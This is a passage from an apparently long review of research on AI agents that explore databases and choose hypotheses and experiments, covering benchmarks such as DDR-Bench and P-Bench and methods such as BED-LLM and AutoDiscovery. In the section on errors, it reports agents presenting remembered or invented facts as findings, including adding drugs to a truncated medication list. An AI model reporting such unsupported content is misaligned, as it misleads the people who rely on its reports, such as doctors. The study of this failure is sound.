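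The gap between notes and reports is also large for companies. DeepSeek-V3.2's notes supported 61% of the facts and its reports 38%, so someone who read only the report would miss much of what the agent had found. Part of the gap may arise because the notes contain more text and so have more chances to match a fact. But GPT-5.1's reports scored about seven points higher than its notes on both patients and companies. A report can combine results from several rounds, whereas each note covers just one.

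Liu and colleagues' project page lists the same top score and no models beyond those in the paper. The newest of these, including GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, so the percentages reflect what models could do about a year ago. Current models would probably score higher.

The checklist might also undervalue a model that finds useful things that aren't on it. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected the notes that had not supported any checklist fact. GPT-5 mini compared two models' leftover notes about the same patient, person or company and chose the more useful set. The resulting ranking of models closely matched the checklist ranking, which suggests that the checklist isn't biased against models that look for other things. But GPT-5 mini judged usefulness from the notes alone, without checking whether they were true.

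### Late gains from targeted queries

Since the notes accumulate, Liu and colleagues could compute a score after every round. For most models, the score rose slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off. The rapid rise began later in several of the models with the highest final scores, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. These models spent longer exploring the database before they began to collect useful facts.

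When plotted against tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, the curve instead stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply, with no clear plateau. Most of the tokens come from query results, and broad early queries return a lot of text. Late queries by the best models return very little, often a yes or no, because the query contains the hypothesis to check. In Claude's run on the stroke patient, for example, the late count of risk factors returned five numbers.

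Early exploration can also prevent mistakes later. About ten rounds into a run of about 80 on the oil refiner Phillips 66, the agent noticed that the rows for fiscal year 2024 included revenue from earlier years, because annual reports repeat old figures for comparison. From then on, it selected only rows in which the fiscal year matched the year the accounting period ended. Without this filter, it could have reported the 2022 revenue of $170.0 billion as the figure for 2024, when revenue was $143.2 billion.

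Liu and colleagues describe this behaviour as implicit planning, which is an interpretation of the traces. The sequence of queries looks as if the agent were following a plan, though no single response lays one out. The curves compare different models, so they don't show that a given model would do better if it were told to wait longer before narrowing its search.

### Coverage and focus

An agent can explore too narrowly by using only a few of the available fields, or too diffusely by never returning to the important ones. Liu and colleagues measure the first with coverage, the share of all fields that the agent accessed at least once. They measure the second with normalised exploration entropy:

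*H*ₙₒᵣₘ = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ) / log₂ *n*

Here *n* is the number of different fields the agent accessed, and *p*ᵢ is the share of its accesses that went to field *i*. The numerator is the entropy of the accesses, which is highest when they are spread evenly. Dividing by log₂ *n*, the highest possible entropy, puts the scores for all databases on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose an agent accesses four fields 7, 1, 1 and 1 times. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of about 1.36. The maximum for four fields is log₂ 4 = 2, so the normalised entropy is 1.36 / 2, or about 0.68. It would be 1 if the agent accessed all four fields equally often. If the database had 40 fields, coverage would be 10% in both cases, because coverage doesn't depend on how evenly the agent spreads its accesses.

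Claude and GPT models consistently combined moderate coverage with moderate entropy across patients and companies, while GLM-4.6 varied much more. Qwen and Gemini models tended to access few fields and spread their accesses evenly among them. Across all models, runs that avoided extremes of coverage and entropy scored higher, especially on hospital records. Liu and colleagues left out the sensor data because almost every model accessed every field there.

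The evidence linking balanced access to accuracy is the shading of points in a scatter plot, which doesn't establish that balance causes good results. Easy cases might produce both balanced access and high scores. The measures also don't capture what an agent does with a field. Reading a column of diagnoses seven times in the same way would lower the entropy just as much as testing seven different hypotheses about it.

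### Deciding when to stop

The agents were told to finish only when they could gather nothing more, but some stopped while their scores were still rising. Stronger models generally ran longer. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from 2025, averaged 15 rounds per patient, while Claude's run on the stroke patient lasted about 60 rounds.

To study the decision itself, Liu and colleagues took runs by several Qwen models, cut them off after different numbers of rounds, and computed how likely the model was to finish at that point:

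(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, the run so far)

The formula gives the average log probability of the *N* tokens *t*ᵢ in the message that ends the run. A higher value means the model is more likely to stop. For Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next, this value rose steadily as the agent gathered more information. But for the older Qwen2.5 models it went up and down, which suggests that their stopping points were closer to arbitrary.

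A model can show a steady rise and still stop at the wrong time. Qwen3-Next had the highest and most stable values, but its findings supported only 31% of the facts overall. The measure shows when a model is ready to write its report, which can be long before it has found most of what is in the database.

Newer models also stop early on other long tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examines AutoLab, a benchmark that gives agents a fixed budget and lets them keep improving their work. In 65.6% of runs, the agent stopped by itself, at a median of 32% of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at a median of 21%, while some other models typically used the whole budget.

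The timing suggests that submitting work, rather than running out of ideas, leads agents to stop. Among comparable runs, those that had improved more recently were more likely to stop, because improvements tend to come with submissions and agents tend to stop just after submitting. Once the analysis accounted for how recently an agent had submitted work, recent improvement no longer predicted stopping. If data agents behave similarly, writing up a first set of findings could itself lead an agent to stop, even if more findings remain in the database.

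Telling agents to explore for longer may not solve the problem. In the pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often explored too little and settled on an approach too quickly. The researchers therefore required a minimum period of early exploration, but the agents still committed to unpromising approaches too soon. Agents can also explore too little when they have no task to complete. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps to explore three interactive environments, and open models discovered few of the important objects, places and states.

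### Model size, training and reasoning

Liu and colleagues studied what makes a model better at this kind of exploration. They used the Qwen family because it includes open models of many sizes and several generations. Among Qwen2.5 models, a tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) raised the final score by less than 3%, and smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. Versions that could read much longer contexts did not consistently do better or run for more rounds.

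The model's generation mattered more than its size. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-Next, which use only 4 billion and 3 billion parameters for each token, explored for more rounds than Qwen2.5 models on the patient and company data. On the sensor data, they ran for about as many rounds but scored higher. Liu and colleagues credit training that emphasised reasoning and tool use. That is plausible, but the generations also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. The experiments on size also used models with little training as agents, and size might matter more in models with more of that training.

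They then let Qwen3-Next-80B write more reasoning in each round. In a separate experiment, they replaced the full record of older rounds with a memory note that the model could read and update.

| Data | Setting | Rounds | Notes | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Default | 27.9 | 45.6% | 31.1% |
| Companies | More reasoning | 11.9 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Companies | Memory note | 18.3 | 37.3% | 25.2% |
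| Sensors | Default | 12.9 | 35.4% | 32.9% |
| Sensors | More reasoning | 9.4 | 36.8% | 33.1% |
| Sensors | Memory note | 20.5 | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| Hospital | Default | 14.6 | 16.8% | 20.8% |
| Hospital | More reasoning | 11.5 | 16.7% | 20.7% |
| Hospital | Memory note | 18.3 | 15.6% | 14.3% |

When exploring companies, the model wrote an average of 1.2 tokens of reasoning per round by default. With the larger reasoning budget, it wrote 358 per round but ran for fewer than half as many rounds. Its notes then supported fewer facts, but its reports supported more. The extra reasoning changed little on the patient and sensor data. Reasoning and querying seem to have substituted for each other, so a scaffold that fixes the amount of reasoning in advance may cause the agent to query too little.

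With the memory note, which was meant to give the model a cleaner summary of what it had learned, the model often read more data in each round, and total token use rose on all three databases. Report scores fell by six points on companies and patients and rose by three points on sensor data. Some of the drop may have come from replacing the agent's history with a summary, which can lose details the report needs.

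More elaborate scaffolds usually did even worse. Liu and colleagues compared the plain ReAct loop with three alternatives: one that writes a plan first, one with a different kind of memory, and one that divides the work among several agents. They tested each with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5 mini on all three databases, and the plain loop scored higher in 25 of the 27 comparisons. The two exceptions were on the companies database, where planning first raised the scores of Qwen3-30B and GPT-5 mini by three to five points. Dividing the work among several agents cut GPT-5 mini's score on the patients database from 28.8% to 12.7%. The alternatives were general-purpose designs that nobody had tuned for the task, so a tuned design might still help.

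### Giving the agent the questions

An agent can miss a fact because it never looked for it, or because it looked and failed to find it. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues turned each checklist fact into a question and gave the questions to Qwen3-Next-80B.

| Qwen3-Next-80B | Companies | Hospital | Sensors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question, notes | 45.6% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 32.6% |
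| No question, final report | 31.1% | 20.8% | 32.9% | 28.3% |
| Explicit questions | 70.6% | 27.1% | 32.0% | 43.2% |

When the model was given questions, its average score was 11 points higher than for its notes from open-ended runs and 15 points higher than for its final reports. The difference was largest for companies, where the model could find many facts when asked but had not looked for them on its own. This is the most direct evidence that choosing questions is a separate difficulty from answering them.

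However, having to choose what to look for probably hurts performance less than the difference suggests. Some questions reveal part of the answer. One asks whether a patient had a laparoscopic left salpingo-oophorectomy (removal of an ovary and fallopian tube through small incisions), so the agent only needs to search for that operation, and the answer is yes. Explicit questions also let the agent focus on one fact at a time, whereas in an open-ended run it has to cover about eight facts per patient or company without knowing what they are.

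The hospital tables may not contain all of the facts. Even with an explicit question, Qwen failed to support 73% of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet supported 34% without any questions, so the tables can support more facts than Qwen found, but nobody knows how many more. An experienced clinician with the same tables and plenty of time could provide an estimate. Without one, a low score on patients may reflect poor exploration, poor medical reasoning, or facts that appear only in the doctors' notes.

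Questions didn't help with the sensor data. This fits with the other scores there, which are close to what guessing would produce.

### Errors and unsupported findings

To find out why agents missed facts, Liu and colleagues read the traces behind 206 failures, sampled across all models and databases. They attributed 58% to insufficient exploration. In some cases, the agent never opened the relevant table or field, mostly because it stopped too soon. In others, it found the right data but never wrote a query complex enough to extract the answer.

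Most of the remaining failures happened after the agent had the data. Some agents reported a statistic without interpreting it, or read a downward trend as an upward one. Stronger models often made assumptions or causal claims that the data didn't support. Weaker ones kept debugging the same call, or left important findings out of their reports. The 58% figure depends on the experts' judgment that the tables can reveal every fact. If they were wrong, some failures classified as insufficient exploration were unavoidable.

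Agents can also report things they did not find in the data. The hospital database and the annual reports both predate the models' training, so a model might remember facts about a company and report them as findings. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,850 findings from ten models and compared each with everything the model had read and written to produce it. They counted the findings that contained a correct fact the model could not have inferred from that material.

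Averaged over the three databases, the rate ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 4.1%. The highest rate on a single database was 9.1%, for MiniMax-M2 on the patient database. Models with higher rates did not score significantly better on the checklist, so memory probably doesn't explain the ranking. However, a comparison of ten models could miss a modest effect.

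These percentages count only unsupported statements that were true, because the purpose was to detect remembered facts. They exclude any finding that was both unsupported and false, and any wrong conclusion from a correct query. DDR-Bench therefore does not estimate how many of an agent's findings are false.

The unsupported findings were often plausible. When analyzing companies, models tended to attribute a change in the accounts to a real event, such as an acquisition, that did not appear in the data. The Phillips 66 report similarly attributes the 2022 revenue peak to the rise in energy prices after the pandemic, an explanation that is true but probably came from the model's training.

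Some errors in the patient data came from SQL queries that limited the number of rows returned. The model received only part of a medication list and added other drugs that patients with the same condition usually take. This didn't affect the checklist scores, but a doctor who relied on the list could make a dangerous mistake. Each note in DDR-Bench links to the query and result behind it, so a careful reader could find that the extra drugs were not in the data.

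## Choosing the next hypothesis or experiment

The agents in DDR-Bench chose each query simply by writing it. When an agent has several hypotheses and a limited budget, a program can help it choose more carefully. Some programs estimate how much each test would reveal. Others steer the search towards hypotheses related to ones that have produced unexpected results.

### Expected information gain

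In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general way to compare experiments. The expected information gain of a test is the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, with entropy, H, as the measure of uncertainty. For a test *x* with possible outcomes *y*, and a set of hypotheses θ:

EIG(*x*) = H[p(θ)] − average over *y* of H[p(θ | *y*, *x*)]

H[p(θ)] is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the test. The average is the entropy that would remain afterwards, with each outcome weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is.

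Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If four of them predict "yes" on a test and four predict "no", either answer leaves four hypotheses and 2 bits of entropy, so the information gain is 1 bit. If one predicts "yes" and seven predict "no", the test has a 1/8 chance of leaving one hypothesis and a 7/8 chance of leaving seven. The expected remaining entropy is 7/8 × log₂ 7, or about 2.46 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.54 bits.

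The same quantity has another form, which is often easier to compute:

EIG(*x*) = H[p(*y* | *x*)] − average over θ of H[p(*y* | θ, *x*)]

Here H[p(*y* | *x*)] is the agent's current uncertainty about the outcome. The average is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew which hypothesis was true. That average matters when tests are noisy. If the test that splits the hypotheses four and four gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, its gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53, slightly less than the gain from a perfectly reliable test that splits them one and seven.

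In the clinic example, suppose the agent considers "Mondays matter" and "long waits matter" equally likely. Splitting the table by wait would give it close to 1 bit of information, but counting Mondays again would give it almost none, because both hypotheses predict the same result.

To use the formula, an agent needs a list of hypotheses, a probability for each, and the probability of every outcome under each hypothesis. In a designed experiment, these usually come from a statistical model that someone has written down. For an open question about an unfamiliar subject, a language model may be the only source.

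### Using a language model's own probabilities

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tried this on the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden animal, celebrity or object by asking yes/no questions. Each turn has four steps:

1. The model lists possible answers. The program discards any that conflict with earlier replies and gives the rest equal probability.
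2. The model proposes several questions that would split the list.
3. For each question and each possible answer on the list, the program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", and computes the expected information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest gain and records the reply.

Suppose the player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. With invented numbers, asking "Is this person European?" might gain 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, while asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal might gain only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. The reply to the second question is almost as uncertain as the reply to the first, but it would reveal almost nothing about who the man is, because the model would be almost as unsure of the reply even if it knew his identity.

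The table gives the share of games that GPT-4o won with different ways of choosing questions, out of 100 targets in each category.

| How the question was chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o wrote it directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o picked from BED-LLM's candidates | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Program picked the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
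| BED-LLM without discarding inconsistent answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

BED-LLM's win rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than direct prompting's across six models from 2024 and all three categories. GPT-4o could propose good questions but was much worse at picking the best one. The formula depends heavily on the beliefs it starts from. In the last row, where the list included answers that earlier replies had ruled out, calculating the gain did worse than direct prompting in two of the three categories.

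Another language model answered the questions in this game, most of which have clear answers. Choudhury and colleagues also had models learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users, whose replies are harder to predict. BED-LLM helped here too, improving the recommendations, but choosing the question with the most uncertain reply did no better than direct prompting.

Newer models may have less need for a harness like BED-LLM's. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that modern reasoning models could do about as well by updating their own beliefs.

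### Tests that separate rival hypotheses

A language model can't easily give a probability for every reading an instrument might produce. But if each hypothesis is an equation, a program can calculate its predictions. LLM-AutoSciLab, the system from Kabra and colleagues that groups hypotheses into families, chooses experiments by comparing those predictions.

Suppose two competing hypotheses are equations for an enzyme's reaction rate. In one, the rate levels off as the concentration of the enzyme's raw material increases, and in the other it keeps rising. Both may fit the data well at low concentrations, so another measurement there would be nearly useless, but one at a high concentration would distinguish them. LLM-AutoSciLab has a language model suggest regions to search, then runs the experiment within them for which the equations' predictions differ most.

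After each experiment, the program refits the equations to all the data so far. It also refits them to random resamples of the data, and its confidence rises if the results stay much the same. While confidence is low, it keeps testing where the hypotheses make different predictions. Once confidence passes a threshold, it chooses experiments that help determine the details of the leading equation.

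Kabra and colleagues tested the system on simulated experiments with GPT-4o-mini and a fixed budget. The table gives the share of problems in which each method recovered the exact form of the hidden law or network.

| Problem | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Altered physical laws (NewtonBench) | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| Enzyme reaction rates | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Gene networks | 31.1% | 6.7% |

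An equation can fit the data without being the right law. On the NewtonBench physics problems, PySR, a program that searches for equations in fixed data, matched the numbers in 74.5% of cases but recovered the right law in only 24.1%. On the enzyme problems, LLM-AutoSciLab's overall lead was small. Conventional Bayesian experimental design solved more of the easy ones (78% against 56%), but it solved none of the hard ones, which involve unusual mechanisms, while LLM-AutoSciLab solved 43% of them.

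The strongest competing methods that chose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match these results. That range is uncertain because the same paper also reports that, on two of the three benchmarks, the second-best method still hadn't matched them with five times the budget. Removing the selection rule substantially lowered performance on all three benchmarks, which is stronger evidence that the rule helps.

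The simulators for the physical laws return values without measurement noise. In a real laboratory, the point where predictions differ most might also be where measurements are least reliable, so a rule based only on disagreement could lead to a poor choice of experiment. No choice of experiment can identify the right hypothesis if it isn't on the list.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) addresses this second problem by checking how well the best current model predicts new data. If the errors are too large, the program prompts a language model for new candidates. It does everything else by calculation, including choosing each experiment using an approximation of expected information gain.

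Murphy reports that this agent needed fewer experiments than the methods he compared it with, including LLM-AutoSciLab on the enzyme problems, where both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna. After 15 experiments on each of three example laws, Murphy's agent predicted reaction rates better than LLM-AutoSciLab for two. For the third, in which the rate keeps rising, it chose an equation that levels off, and LLM-AutoSciLab predicted better. Murphy also applied the agent to BoxingGym, a 2025 set of simple experimental problems in fields from psychology to ecology, and reports good predictions there.

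### What agents choose unaided

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, October 2026) directly studied how agents experiment without such help. Each agent had to find a hidden formula, such as A + B/C, with three to five variables and only basic arithmetic. It could set the variables to any values, read the result, think, propose a formula and try again. With three variables, it could try up to 19 settings. The study used 174 formulas and seven models, all from 2023 or 2024, with no calculator or code.

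Two researchers labelled 10,926 steps from three of the models. An exploration step counted as strategic if it changed just one variable, which lets the agent attribute any change in the result to that variable. Without examples or guidance, only 21.6% of the steps were strategic. In the rest, the agents changed several variables at once or repeated a setting they had already tried. Changing several variables at once can reveal interactions between them, but statisticians who do this plan the combinations so that they can separate the effects afterwards.

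The agents also tended to keep their first hypotheses. Qwen2.5-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis in 44% of the unaided runs in which it proposed more than one (standard error 13 points). Other revisions often just added a number to the previous formula. Knežević and colleagues suggest that this may be confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. However, they did not label whether each new setting could have contradicted the agent's current formula, so the study provides only indirect evidence that agents choose tests that favour it.

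Guidance based on methods for teaching science to students made a large difference to behaviour. The program prompted the agent to change one variable at a time, to describe how the result responded, and to propose a formula only after collecting enough data. The share of strategic steps rose to 91.6%. Success rose much less:

| Model, without examples | Unaided | With answer checking only | With full guidance |
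|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% | 8.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

The full guidance included a checker that indicated whether the agent's formula was right and let it try again. No one exploring real data would have this help. For GPT-4o, the checker alone produced the same gain as the full guidance. For the other two models in the table, most of the gain came from the rest of the guidance.

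Poor choice of tests explains only part of the failure, because the models usually did not work out the formula even when given well-chosen data. In another version, the researchers changed one variable at a time themselves and gave the agents the results. Llama found 14.9% of the formulas, the same as when a similar agent chose its own settings. Qwen2.5-32B improved from 4.6% to 10.3%, but GPT-4o fell from 21.8% to 16.7%.

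In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs in which a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, designed experiments in a plain ReAct loop. On the enzyme problems, these runs most often failed because the agent considered too narrow a range of hypotheses or didn't follow up a relevant lead.

EpiCompass keeps a tree of hypotheses, with the results that support or contradict each one and the questions that remain open. The model then proposes four new hypotheses and chooses the one it seems likely to learn most from, reasoning in words rather than calculating information gain. The relative improvement in accuracy over the strongest other method in each setting was up to 21.0% on the enzyme problems and up to 19.9% on NewtonBench. In BED-LLM, the best method for choosing questions was a calculation, but a newer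 model's judgement may also help when it has a good record of the evidence. EpiCompass also includes a final check of the answer, so not all of the gain comes from choosing better hypotheses.

### Searching for surprises

In all of these tasks, the agent has a specific goal. An agent exploring a dataset without a question has no fixed list of rival hypotheses and no single answer that would end the search. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed for this situation. The system tests many hypotheses and measures how much each result changes a language model's beliefs. It then concentrates its search around the hypotheses whose results changed those beliefs most.

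To begin each test, a language model uses a description of the dataset and the earlier experiments on the same branch of the search to propose a new analysis. Another call to the model predicts the outcome, and this prediction is the hypothesis. Before running the analysis, the program prompts the model *n* times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, showing it only the hypothesis. The answers vary because the model generates them with some randomness. GPT-4o generated 30 answers for each hypothesis.

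If *k* of the *n* answers are "true", the program represents the model's prior belief as a Beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertainty about a probability:

prior = Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and larger values of *a* and *b* give a narrower curve. The model then writes Python code for the analysis, with up to six attempts, and further calls interpret the output and check it against the plan. The program asks the true/false question *n* more times, now with the results in the prompt. If *m* answers are "true" this time, it adds them to the earlier counts:

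posterior = Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + (*n* − *k*) + (*n* − *m*))

Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and 1 time out of 10 afterwards. The prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The posterior is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of about 0.45.

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how different the two distributions are. In this example it is about 2.4 in natural-log units. Its average over the possible outcomes of a test is the expected information gain, so the surprise is the information gained from the outcome that occurred.

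AutoDiscovery counts a result as a surprise only if the mean crosses or reaches 0.5, so the fall from 0.75 to 0.45 counts. If all 10 answers after the test had been "true", the mean would have risen to 0.86, and the result would not have counted because it would only have strengthened an existing belief.

This rule can miss a result that overturns a very firm belief. If the model answers "true" 10 times out of 10 before the test and once afterwards, the mean falls from 0.92 to 0.55. The program records no surprise, even though the result contradicts the belief just as strongly as before.

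The search uses a tree in which each node is a hypothesis and its children are follow-ups. To decide where to add the next one, the program compares nodes with this score:

UCT(*H*) = *S*(*H*) / *N*(*H*) + *C* × √(2 log *N*(parent) / *N*(*H*))

*S*(*H*) is the number of surprises among the hypothesis *H* and its descendants, *N*(*H*) is the number of visits to that part of the tree, and *C* sets the weight on exploration. Like HypoGeniC's reward, the score favours branches that have done well and branches that the program has rarely tried. A separate rule allows a node more children as its visits increase, so the program can follow up a promising hypothesis in several ways. After each test, the program updates the counts from the tested node up to the root.

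### Surprising to the model and to people

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than four other search methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. These methods included generating each hypothesis independently, following a single chain, and a greedy search that always expanded the most successful node.

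The tree search may matter less with better models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with o4-mini, an early reasoning model, the tree search did no better than the greedy search. They suggest that reasoning models propose fewer duplicates, which would remove one of the tree search's main advantages.

This comparison shows only that the search finds what it is designed to find. To learn whether people would also be surprised, the team used the survey platform Prolific to recruit raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. Of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery marked as surprising, 67% also surprised the raters (95% confidence interval 63–71%). The figure was 11% when the search instead favoured hypotheses that the model itself called surprising, 15% when the model looked for interesting hypotheses,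 and 21% when it looked for useful ones.

That is a large difference, but the ratings behind it have limits. A technical degree doesn't make someone an expert on freshwater fish or mortgage lending, although the figure was still 62% among raters who said they were very familiar with the subject. The typical rater spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Raters also reported their belief in each hypothesis only once, with no second rating after seeing the evidence, so a rater's "surprise" seems to mean that their guess disagreed with the agent's result. A coding error that reversed the result could therefore also have produced a surprise.

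People also didn't find AutoDiscovery's surprising hypotheses more interesting or useful than those from the other three methods. Raters gave AutoDiscovery's an average of 0.73 out of 1 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness, while the other methods averaged 0.73–0.76 and 0.78–0.80. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Another possible reading is that people don't find a hypothesis more interesting or useful just because it surprises them.

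### Ignorance, mistakes and chance

A result may surprise a model because the model knows little about the subject. AutoDiscovery would reward rediscovering a fact from a specialist textbook if GPT-4o did not know it. Its designers accept this because their stated aim is to expand what the model knows. They expect the gap between models and people to shrink as models improve, especially if the models can look up published work, and they propose including the literature when measuring surprise. Until then, someone has to check whether a finding is new to the field.

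A result can also be surprising because the analysis contains an error. In 175 tests from one dataset, annotators judged 98.6% of the experiments valid and 98.0% of the implementations faithful to the plan. The annotators, who had co-written the paper, worked from the plan, the analysis and a summary of the review, so they could have missed a mistake that was visible only in the code.

Errors are more common among surprises than among tests in general, because a faulty test is more likely than a sound one to contradict a sensible expectation. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, a follow-up by the same group (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), each run of 200 hypotheses produced about 85 surprises. If 2% of the tests were faulty and every fault caused a surprise, faults would account for about 4 of the 85. That would be tolerable in a list of leads for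 a person to check, but the rate could be higher on messier datasets. The limitations listed in AutoDiscovery include models introducing attributes that the dataset doesn't contain.

Chance can make a test support a false hypothesis or miss a true one. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses each have a 5% probability of being true, and a test detects 80% of real effects but also gives a positive result for 5% of false hypotheses. It will support about 40 true hypotheses and 48 false ones, so more than half of the positive results will be wrong. If each hypothesis instead had a 50% probability of being true, only about 6% of the positive results would be wrong. A search that favors unlikely positive results will therefore collect many flukes unless it requires stronger evidence for them.

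Most of GPT-4o's surprises went the other way, from predicting an effect to finding no support for it. Such a result may mean only that the dataset was too small. In one printed example, the agent uses data from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes the relationship between brain pathology and memory scores. The p-value is 0.98, and the estimate is close to zero but uncertain. A model that had predicted an effect might then switch to "false", although a sample of 80 people could easily miss a modest effect. The Beta formula doesn't include sample size, so the model has to account for it when it answers.

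### Revised rules and repeated discoveries

Agarwal and colleagues changed several parts of the method in February 2026. The search now rewards the size of the shift in the mean instead of using an all-or-nothing threshold, so overturning a very firm belief also earns a reward. The model chooses from five answers ranging from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a simple true/false choice exaggerated moderate beliefs. It can also decline to comment, which leaves a wide distribution and so distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. A new setting controls how much the results count relative to the prior.

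The program also now searches promising branches more deeply, which produces more complex hypotheses, and runs several tests at once. On two cancer datasets, it tested 500 hypotheses in about eight hours, the time it had previously needed for 100. Researchers can also supply their own initial experiments. The changelog does not include a new study with human raters.

Even with these changes, the program still measures the prior by showing the model each hypothesis without the earlier findings. If the agent has already found that long waits lead to missed appointments, the same pattern among older patients should be less surprising, but the program could count it as a new surprise and keep searching the same area.

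In the follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues asked experts in neuroscience and social science to review 50 hypotheses in each field, each alongside the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The experts judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, and 8 of the 32 in social science.

The revised method shows the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. On five datasets, with GPT-5 mini supplying the beliefs, this cut the average number of surprises from 85 to 53 per run of 200 hypotheses. About half of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier findings sometimes moved the prior away from the eventual result, which created new surprises equal to 16% of the original number.

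Using these better priors to calculate the reward did not improve the search, which found almost the same number of hypotheses that remained surprising. Changing how the program picks the next hypothesis to test did help. It now skips a candidate if the earlier findings already move the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, and favours candidates that differ most from what it has tested. Together, these changes produced 30.6% more surprises that the earlier findings had not led the model to expect.

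The new priors depend on the earlier results being correct. If an early test contains a coding error, the model may assign a high probability to the mistaken pattern, and later tests that repeat the error will look unsurprising. A correct test that contradicts the pattern would be surprising, and a person who followed it up could find the original mistake.

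## Testing a hypothesis without fooling oneself

Choosing a promising hypothesis is of little use if the test gives the wrong answer. An agent can make a mistake at any step between the hypothesis it starts with and the p-value it reports. Even if every test is sound, an agent that runs hundreds of them will find some patterns that are due to chance.

### From a sentence to a p-value

Suppose the clinic agent is testing the claim that long waits make patients miss appointments. It first has to match the claim's terms to columns in the table. It could measure the wait from the booking date to the appointment date, but if a patient rescheduled, the table may hold only the later booking. The agent then needs an implication that the data could contradict, such as the one it tested earlier by comparing patients with themselves. Finally, it has to choose a statistical test, write the code and interpret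 the output.

Matching words to columns is harder in a large, unfamiliar database. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 178 government datasets averaging about 210,000 rows. The questions paraphrase the column names, and more than a third of the datasets consist of several tables. The paper reports low accuracy even for the best models tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But some questions also require merging tables or drawing charts, so the scores don't measure only how well models match words to columns.

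In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured errors in the later steps. Their benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks based on published research and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. The agent gets a question and a dataset and must choose a statistical test itself. It runs the test in R, a statistical programming language, then reports a p-value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis that there is no effect.

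A conclusion counts as correct if it matches that of a reference analysis at the 5% level. A stricter score also requires the agent's p-value to be close to the reference p-value. If the reference p-value is 0.03, the agent's must lie between about 0.008 and 0.05. The hard tasks require methods with more demanding assumptions, such as survival analysis, or contain planted problems, such as extreme values.

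| Model | Easy: right conclusion | Easy: right p-value too | Hard: right conclusion | Hard: right p-value too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Fisher-R1-14B is a small model that Miao and colleagues trained on simulated tests with known answers. All three models reached the right conclusion far more often than the right p-value. Because there are only two possible conclusions, an agent can easily reach the right one through a faulty analysis. Scoring the p-value is stricter, but it may be too harsh in some cases because another defensible method can give a different p-value.

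In one task, GPT-5.4 tested whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. It noticed a few extreme values but fitted a straight line anyway, and those points made the result significant. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant association.

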